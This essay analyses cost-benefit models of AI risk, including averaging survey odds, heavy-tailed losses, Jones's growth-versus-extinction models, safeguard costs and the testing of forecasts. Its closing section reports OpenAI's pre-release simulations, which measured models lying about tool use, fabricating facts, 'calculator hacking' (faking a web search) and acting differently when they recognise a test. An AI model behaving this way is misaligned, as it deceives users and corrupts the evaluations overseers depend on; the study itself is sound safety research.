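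*'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a headline figure of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. The calculation converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. In the comments, several readers objected that the figure should be the ordinary arithmetic mean, which is six times as high. The numbers from this exchange are good evidence for their view.

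| | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply random draws, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The geometric mean gives two answers more than tenfold apart, depending on when one takes it. The arithmetic mean gives nearly the same answer both ways because the draws are independent, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Froolow attributes the small difference to missing survey answers. Calculating the arithmetic mean alone therefore doesn't require the 5,000 runs.

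One commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest, illustrated the objection with a bet. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, at which the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, at which the bet would lose money on average and should be refused. But someone who took many such bets would win about a quarter of them and make money, so refusing is a mistake.

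The same holds for the safeguard. If the probability has a 75% chance of being 0.4% and a 25% chance of being 2%, its geometric mean is about 0.6%. A developer who used that figure would think the safeguard loses $10 million a year when it breaks even. The expected benefit is proportional to the probability, so only the arithmetic mean gives it correctly.

The geometric mean is easier to justify at an earlier stage, when a modeller pools several forecasters' guesses at the same quantity and doesn't want one extreme answer to dominate. The commenter accepted this and proposed pooling the forecasts for each parameter geometrically, building a distribution around the pooled values, and taking the arithmetic mean at the end. That seems right to the extent that the spread in the answers comes from forecasters' error. If the spread reflects a real possibility that the high answer is correct, pooling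 geometrically at the start discards the same information as doing so at the end.

Froolow replied that the choice of average matters less than the distribution, and that any single number is a poor basis for action. He gives the example of a house that has a 50% yearly chance of fire if a certain bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who knows only that the average is about 10% might buy expensive insurance, when it would be more sensible to find out who did the wiring and then either replace it or stop worrying. This is another case of the value of information, which depends on the whole distribution. For a yes-or-no purchase with no time to investigate, the mean is enough.

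The distribution is useful only if it separates situations that someone could tell apart. The commenter pointed out that a 10% risk can correctly be described as an equal chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 1% and 19%. Another reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%, one because they think survival depends on a coin flip in 2040, and the other because they think controlling AI will turn out to be either very easy or nearly impossible. Research could settle the matter only if the second is right, but the survey records the same answer for both. Froolow suggests that information about which kind of world we live in could be worth trillions of dollars, but the survey doesn't contain the evidence needed to support this.

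Choosing a different average doesn't fix the inputs either. When respondents estimated the overall probability directly, the geometric mean of their answers was 23.2%, but multiplying each person's six step estimates gives a geometric mean of 2.3%. Unless many respondents had other routes to catastrophe in mind, their step estimates contradict their overall estimates. The result also depends heavily on a few people, since it rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow dropped the lowest tenth of the answers.

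### Inputs that move together

Froolow warns that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", because it draws the probability of each step separately. The survey answers show some correlation. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and three of those ten gave at least three. If the same number of low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect about 0.3 respondents to have given three or more.

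For a safeguard, correlation matters because the mean of a product is no longer the product of the means:

mean of (probability × loss) = mean probability × mean loss + covariance

The covariance is positive if probability and loss tend to be high together, which is likely when both depend on how capable AI systems become. In the invented figures below, the safeguard also works less well against more capable systems.

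| | Less capable AI (50% chance) | More capable AI (50% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an incident per year | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Loss | $2 billion | $18 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $180 million | $92 million |
| Share of risk removed | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected benefit per year | $3.2 million | $36 million | $19.6 million |

A modeller who multiplies the three averages gets an expected benefit of 0.6% × $10 billion × 50%, or $30 million, and rejects the $40 million safeguard. One who notices that probability and loss rise together, but still assumes that the safeguard always removes half the risk, gets $46 million and buys it. With all three inputs linked, the benefit is $19.6 million, so the safeguard should be rejected. In this example, correcting only the first correlation leads to a worse decision than ignoring both.

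According to Jackson and colleagues, simpler FAIR-style models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. The usual alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability for each combination. Touzet and colleagues also describe copulas, functions that link separate distributions without saying what causes the link. Both require more numbers from experts, and the network's structure is an assumption that is hard to check. The table shows a simpler method that is often good enough, in which the analyst names the common cause, estimates every parameter separately for each value of that cause, and averages only at the end.

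Repeated attempts are correlated too. Touzet and colleagues note that attackers learn from failure, so the 101st phishing attempt does not come from the same distribution as the first hundred. A model that assumes it does will understate the chance that one eventually gets through.

### When the worst losses dominate

The $10 billion loss has so far been a single figure. Real losses vary, and in some fields a few extreme cases account for most of the total. The standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

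(smallest loss / x)^a

The tail is heavier when a is smaller. If a is above 1, the mean loss is the smallest loss times a / (a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

Suppose the smallest loss is $1 billion. With a = 1.5, the median loss is $1.6 billion and the mean is $3 billion. With a = 1.1, the median is only slightly higher, at $1.9 billion, but the mean is $11 billion. The break-even probability of the $40 million safeguard falls from 2.7% to 0.7%. The modeller would need data on the largest losses to distinguish the two cases. About one incident in 1,000 exceeds $100 billion in the first case and one in 160 in the second, so a few dozen incidents would usually include no loss that large in either case.

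With a = 1.1, the largest 0.01% of losses contribute 43% of the mean. A simulation of 10,000 incidents has a 37% chance of missing all of them, which makes its average much too low. More runs fix that problem, but they can't show whether 1.1 was the right value.

The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more radical conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where he argued that under some conditions the expected harm of a possible catastrophe has no finite value. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that nobody knows exactly how widely outcomes are spread. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, someone estimating its variance from limited data should predict new outcomes with a wider distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly. More data narrow this distribution but never make its tails thin. Weitzman combined this with a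 standard assumption about welfare, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Together, these make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives an answer.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman capped how bad a catastrophe can be, using a value similar to the one governments place on a statistical life. The result then depends mostly on that cap. In the Pareto example with a = 0.8, the mean loss is infinite without a cap, $16 billion if losses are capped at $1 trillion, and $46 billion if they are capped at $100 trillion. The upper end of the damage range entered in a model acts as a cap, even if the modeller never thought about it.

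William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. If the probability of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and welfare falls like −c^(1−r), where r measures aversion to risk, then expected welfare is finite whenever k + 2 > r. This holds for k = 1.5 and r = 2.5, but not for k = 1 and r = 3.5. Nordhaus also finds the welfare assumption unrealistic, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even at one in 10^1,000,000. Weitzman (2011) answered his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

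For safeguards, the most important point in Nordhaus's reply is that the theorem contains no policy choice. It concerns how bad the outcome might be, but a buyer needs to know how much of the harm a safeguard would remove. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they add the same losses with or without the safeguard and don't affect the comparison. Even with the Pareto losses at a = 0.8, where the mean is infinite, a safeguard that doesn't prevent incidents but halves the first $10 billion of damage saves a finite amount, about $2 billion per incident on average. At $40 million a year, it breaks even at an annual incident probability of 2%.

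Nordhaus proposes repeating the calculation with ever rarer events included and checking whether the best policy keeps changing. He illustrates this test with building codes for earthquakes. The table shows the test for the original safeguard, which halves the chance of an incident, with a = 1.1 and a 1.5% yearly probability.

| Largest loss counted | Mean loss | Yearly benefit | Buy at $40 million? |
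|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.1 billion | $23 million | no |
| $100 billion | $4.7 billion | $35 million | no |
| $1 trillion | $6.0 billion | $45 million | yes |
| $10 trillion | $7.0 billion | $53 million | yes |
| no limit | $11 billion | $82.5 million | yes |

The decision changes only once, at a cap of about $300 billion. The developer therefore needs to decide whether an AI incident could plausibly cost several hundred billion dollars, but not how likely a $10 trillion disaster is. If the price were $60 million, only counting losses above $10 trillion would justify the purchase, and there are no data on losses that large.

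## Published cost-benefit analyses of AI risk and the parameters that decide them

Economists and policy researchers have applied the developer's calculation to whole societies, where AI could kill everyone and reducing that risk may slow economic growth. The result of each analysis below depends largely on one or two inputs that nobody has measured.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

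In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone, to work out when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. Markus' Academy (2025), a Princeton lecture series, summarises two versions of his model. In both, a planner chooses whether to use AI.

Suppose the planner chooses how many years to use AI. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% × 6), so the planner continues. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

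How soon that happens depends on θ, a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when θ is 1 (log utility) and a quarter as much when θ is 2.

| θ | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% |

The two planners agree about AI and its danger. They differ only in how much they think rich people gain from becoming richer, and incident data can't settle that. The yearly risk can also reverse the answer, because neither planner would start if it were above about 1.7%.

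Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, and they valued every year equally, they would accept up to a one-in-three chance of immediate death in exchange. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI will cure diseases, which is as speculative as the extinction risk.

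Mistakes in the calculation can matter as much as wrong inputs. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends the model, calculated how long a pause in AI development should last. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had found local optima instead of global ones. Code with this fault can settle on no pause because a short pause is worse, and miss a much longer pause that is better. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in cases where the error had hidden this result.

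### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of GDP should go to making it safer. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it sets safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

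The model has four main inputs. In the baseline, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The last input is the value of the average American's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption today, or roughly 120 after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting. Future generations count for nothing. The best share of GDP to spend, s, then solves

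e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 reflects how effective the spending is, and the 4.23 combines that with the removable risk and the value of life. The solution is spending of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also varied the inputs one at a time, each by less than tenfold, and the solution stayed above 5% of GDP.

The best share falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It also falls, to 12.5%, if that spending would remove four fifths, because less money is then needed to remove most of the removable risk. Jones then drew the inputs at random ten million times. The average best share was 8.1%, but in a third of the draws it was zero. Each draw solves the problem as if its inputs were known, so 8.1% isn't necessarily the best choice for a government that has to commit before it knows them.

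If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the 4.23 becomes 0.423. The right side is then below 1 even when s is zero, so the first dollar isn't worth spending, as Jones points out. If the risk is 10%, the best share rises from a sixth of GDP to 39.5%.

Spending in the baseline result also exceeds the benefit. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and still leaves a third of that risk in place. The cause appears to be that the equation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Putting both on the same scale divides the value of life by ten.

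| Extinction risk | Best share of GDP, as published | Best share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The 5% and 10% rows come from the equation; Jones published the others. With matching units, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, compared with 0.24% in the original. This check applies to the March 2025 version. The abstract of Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

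Safety spending may still be worthwhile under the corrected numbers. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If that risk fell within the next decade, the corrected model would support spending far more than 1% of GDP on it.

Jones also estimates what the first dollars of safety spending achieve by extrapolating from a guess about what a whole year's GDP would achieve. Under that guess, spending 0.1% of one year's GDP removes 0.07% of the removable risk, a reduction worth less than half its cost. If the same money went to the most promising safety projects first and removed 1% of the removable risk, the reduction would be worth six times its cost. The effectiveness of the first dollars therefore matters at least as much to the result as the extinction risk does, and Jones has no data on it.

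In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number. The general case for spending more doesn't depend on this one model, though. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

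### Asking what would have to be true

In October 2025, the research institute RAND published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. Jackson and Frelinger ask what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. They construct plausible AI incidents by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs of these AI incidents range from millions of dollars to billions or more.

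This approach starts with the cost of a safeguard and calculates how probable an incident must be for the safeguard to break even, or how frequent if incidents are common. A hypothetical programme that costs $40 million a year and prevents half of all losses would pay for itself if losses without it exceeded $80 million a year. Several combinations of incident frequency and size could produce losses that high.

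| Loss per incident | Break-even frequency | If the programme prevents only 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 16 a year | 160 a year |
| $200 million | one every 2.5 years | four a year |
| $10 billion | one every 125 years | one every 12.5 years |

An analyst can compare the first row with incident records. The last row still needs expert judgement, but only on whether such an incident is likely to happen more than once in 125 years. The last column shows the input that would most easily reverse the result. Prevention, mitigation and response can avert very different shares of losses. A programme that prevents one type of accident does nothing about the others, while a good emergency response may reduce the damage from many types, including unforeseen ones.

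Brian Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the middle of this range deserves more attention than it usually gets. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems despite their safety devices. No single accident would be a national catastrophe, but the total cost of enough of them could offset much of the benefit of AI. A government that considers only extinction would leave these losses out of its cost-benefit analysis.

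Jones's model can also be solved for the extinction risk at which spending breaks even. For 1% of GDP a year over ten years, with matching units, that risk is about 2.5%, so someone who can't choose between 5% and 20% can still conclude that the spending is worthwhile. But this threshold assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove only a fifth, the threshold rises to 7.5%, and a 5% risk no longer justifies the spending.

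The break-even method avoids stating a probability, which is the input people dispute most, but it still needs the cost, the size of the loss and the share prevented. It also assumes that someone can judge whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. An advocate can also choose a loss figure that favors their conclusion, since a loss ten times larger cuts the threshold to a tenth.

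### Which computing to give up

A third type of analysis fixes in advance how much to give up for safety and looks for the best way to do it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether the computing power ("compute") for an AI developer's expanded safety research should come from customers, who would get less service, or from capability research, which would then take longer to produce stronger models.

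In the baseline, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The developer takes 18 months to go from a model that automates coding to one that outperforms the top experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The regulator may reduce the services customers would have received in those months by up to 11.5%, and may delay each advance by up to a year.

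The answer depends on what happens to the research compute once that work is finished. If customers get all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They then lose a lot if the work finishes late, so their overall loss is smaller if they give up some compute now. If customers get none of it, they lose little from a delay, so cutting capability research is better for them. The two options leave customers with the same loss when they end up with 63.5% of the compute.

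The developer's current spending can also reverse the answer, which flips when capability research uses 64% of compute. The larger that share is, the shorter the delay from taking a little away. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would make capability research the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute freed from it. But the 73% may include safety work and other internal uses, so capability research's share could be lower.

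In one scenario, spending on safety early, at customers' expense, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and in a milder scenario from 25% to 14%. Gan bases both scenarios on people's judgements of risk and does not present the figures as estimated probabilities. The 63.5% threshold is the same in both, so the regulator can decide who should pay without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

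Whether the policy is worthwhile depends partly on the starting probability. In both scenarios, the policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. If the starting probability were 2.5% instead of 25% and the policy again halved the hazard, the probability would fall to about 1.3%. Customers would give up the same services for a reduction of 1.2 percentage points instead of 11.

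### Whether safeguards cost what people expect

The price of a safeguard is also a forecast. Two well-known bodies of evidence on such forecasts point in opposite directions.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the actual costs of 28 regulations, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with what regulators had expected. The total cost was lower than expected for 14 of the rules and higher for three. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, studied public investments such as railways and dams and found that planners tended to underestimate the costs and overestimate the benefits.

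The estimators' incentives are part of the explanation. Regulators get much of their cost information from the companies that will have to comply, which have a reason to make the rule look expensive, while promoters of a railway want approval and so have a reason to make it look cheap. Technology also matters, because a regulation often applies to many firms for years, and they keep looking for cheaper ways to comply. A dam, by contrast, is built once, and most surprises during construction make it more expensive.

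Regulations can also cost less than expected because fewer firms comply than the regulator assumed. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high, and that much of the error in total cost came from mispredicting how much the rule would change. Where a rule changed less than predicted, its benefits were probably smaller too. A modeller who uses this evidence to lower the estimated cost of an AI safeguard should therefore check whether to lower its expected benefit as well.

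Neither reference class fits every AI safeguard. Software that checks each conversation resembles the regulations, because engineers can keep improving it after release. A data centre built to keep out a foreign intelligence service is more like a dam, because it is a large, unusual project whose problems appear during construction. The source of the estimate also matters. A developer that opposes a proposed rule may give a cost that is too high, while a safety team asking its own managers for money may give one that is too low.

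A safeguard's cost estimate can go out of date within a year. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that its constitutional classifiers, which look for dangerous content in conversations with its Claude models, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A year later, it reported an overhead of about 1% for a redesigned version. The new design saves computing by giving every conversation a quick first check and sending only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing.

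For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the filter's annual cost would fall from $237 million to $10 million. If the filter halves the chance of a $10 billion incident, the annual incident probability at which it breaks even falls from 4.7% to 0.2%. A developer that rejected the filter in early 2025 because it estimated the risk at 1% a year would be wrong to reject it a year later with the same estimate.

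Both overhead figures come from Anthropic, and they leave out other costs, such as staff time and harmless requests that the filter blocks. Because they are percentages, the dollar cost of a 1% overhead triples if the developer's computing bill triples. The modeller should record the date and system behind each cost figure, and ask for an updated figure before relying on it.

### Precaution when the probability is unknown

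Some people argue that governments should act on AI risk without waiting for an estimate of its probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases this argument on the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's possible threat to human survival.

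Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and say that most experts who warn of it don't claim the probability is high. Their argument requires only a nonzero risk of irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want those who propose restrictions to justify them, while Druzin and colleagues in effect want a justification from those who would leave AI unregulated. They have good reason to, because a society can later reverse excessive regulation but not its own extinction.

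The main objection is that delaying AI also does harm, and some of that harm is irreversible too. Suppose AI would prevent one million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to a million deaths, about 0.0125% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, the delay saves lives on average when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That threshold is low, but showing that the reduction exceeds it requires an estimate of how much the delay reduces the risk, not just evidence that the risk isn't zero.

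Delay can even increase the total risk. In Gan's model, each step to a stronger AI system adds some risk, and further risk accumulates every month that a dangerous system is in use. Slowing research doesn't change the risk from each step, but it gives the monthly risk longer to accumulate. Delay lowers the total risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time.

The principle also doesn't determine how much to spend or which measure to choose. A six-month pause, mandatory testing and a larger budget for safety research are all precautions, and a government can't afford every precaution against every nonzero risk. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate, which would allow a government to start with cheap, reversible measures. These have low break-even points, so a cost-benefit analyst would often recommend them too. The two approaches differ more on expensive measures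 such as a long pause. To justify such a pause, an advocate of precaution would have to estimate how much safer AI would be by the end of it.

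## Testing a model against outcomes

Many of the numbers inside a risk model are forecasts that can later be checked against outcomes. A developer who predicts two incidents next year can compare that figure with the actual count when the year ends. No outcome, however, can determine how much a society should pay to avoid extinction.

### How much one count can tell

Suppose the model forecasts 2 incidents in a year and 5 happen. If incidents are independent and the forecast is right, the Poisson formula gives a 5.3% chance of 5 or more. This one-sided p-value is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the developer can't quite reject the forecast.

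If a model forecasts an average of 2 incidents a year and five occur, the forecast may be too low. Under a Poisson model, the chance of exactly five is 3.6% at a rate of 2 and 15.6% at a rate of 4, so the count favours the higher rate by a factor of 4.3. The count is less surprising if incidents cluster, for example because one flaw can cause several. With an average of 2, the chance of five or more incidents is 5.3% under the Poisson model but 11% under a negative binomial model with dispersion parameter k = 2.

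A test's power is the chance that it detects an error of a given size. If the forecast is two incidents a year, the developer needs to see at least six in a year to reject it at the 5% level. If the true rate is four a year, six or more happen only 21% of the time, so a one-year test misses a doubled rate in about four cases out of five.

To reach the usual power of 80%, the developer has to count incidents over a period long enough that the forecast predicts about nine. The test then rejects the forecast if 15 or more occur, which happens 4% of the time if the forecast is right and 79% of the time if the true rate is double. Showing that a rate has halved, for example because a safeguard worked, takes a period with about 20 predicted incidents.

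| Forecast rate | Time to detect a doubled rate | Time to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 5 months | 1 year |
| 2 a year | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.1 a year | 90 years | 200 years |

AI systems change within months, so only the first row describes a test that a developer could finish while the forecast still applied.

### Backtests, coverage and scores

Modellers who have past records can backtest a model instead of waiting for new outcomes. They fit the model to data up to some date, forecast the period after that date, and compare the forecast with what happened. They also need a simple forecast for comparison, because an average error of 10% is poor if repeating last year's figure gives an average error of 5%.

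If the model gives ranges, the modeller can check their coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. With 90% intervals, about 18 of 20 outcomes should fall inside. A calibrated model has 15 or fewer inside only 4% of the time, while a model whose real coverage is 70% does so about three quarters of the time. Twenty independent outcomes can therefore expose serious overconfidence. But a forecaster who knows nothing can still reach 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide intervals for every absurdly narrow one.

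A proper scoring rule is harder to game because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table shows the average penalty under three rules for four forecasts of an incident that has a 10% chance of happening. Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the incident happens, 0 if not), and the Brier score is the square of that distance. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

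| Forecast | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.340 | 0.130 | 0.441 |

The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, give the lowest penalty to the correct forecast of 10%. Absolute error gives the lowest penalty to a forecast of 0%, so a developer who uses it to choose between risk models will tend to pick one that puts rare events at zero. The Brier score is nearly the same for forecasts of 0% and 10%. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty the first time an incident happens, which makes it suitable where underestimates do more harm than overestimates.

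### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed test of such forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate, before a new model's release, how often it will misbehave. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and pick user messages at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next response. A language model with fixed instructions then grades the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that show it. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

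The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. For the earlier models, the team made its forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered three hypotheses in advance:

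1. The simulation forecasts misbehaviour rates better than the assumption that they stay the same as for the previous model.
2. It forecasts them better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of responses.

Results on the challenging prompts don't measure rates directly, so the team fitted a curve relating earlier models' results on these prompts to those models' actual rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's results into estimated rates.

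The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and froze a second set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The simulation had a better logarithmic score than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047) and scored better in six of the nine categories that both cover. It did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.66). It scored better than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

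The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real results, giving a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047. Two more such combinations would have raised it above 5%. The test also assumes that the categories' errors are independent, but categories such as hate and harassment may well rise and fall together.

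The results changed a good deal between versions.

| Version | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Frozen forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. They had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, and this wrong base rate had made the simulation look better than it was. The other error had weakened the forecasts for challenging prompts. They disclose both errors and say the final 0.047 should not count as a confirmatory result.

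An automated audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the third hypothesis held. The 0.003% threshold reflects the sample size, since a behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses and almost certainly at least ten times. The team assumed that its audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, but its only evidence was one case, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team showed in hindsight that the audit would have caught it before release. A behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 28,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion responses a day.

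### Why a correlation of 0.91 is not calibration

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

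| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assistance with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. A cost-benefit model that used the forecast would have undervalued a safeguard against this behaviour by a factor of 21.

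Correlation is a poor test for such errors because it measures only whether high forecasts go with high outcomes. If someone multiplied all 60 forecasts by ten, the correlation would still be 0.91. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and using the previous model's rates as forecasts gives 0.87.

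Calibration requires forecast rates to match actual rates, and these forecasts tended to be too low. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were below the actual rate, seven were above it, and one was equal to it. For the 11 categories of disallowed content combined, the forecast rate was 222 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 312.

The simulation did better on behaviours that changed a lot between models. Among content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts. For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed this much, and the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for eight of them. It was closer for only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI considers large changes the most important to predict, which is reasonable for a release decision.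 But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that using the previous model's rate as the forecast will perform poorly.

### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations instead of its predecessor's. This splits the error into two parts:

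actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate simulated on new conversations) × (rate simulated on new conversations / rate simulated on old conversations)

In the first ratio, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. The second ratio measures the effect of people using the new model differently. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that the software it used to run the model differed from the version that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

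The two errors can also partly cancel each other, so correcting only the environment error could make a forecast worse. A developer can measure the environment error before the next release by simulating the model already in service and comparing the simulated rate with the actual one.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which edit files and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased agent do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' replies. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, then used a detector to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, the detector wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past replies and read-only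 network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Realism also matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all cases from traditional evaluations.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, which is not much better than chance.

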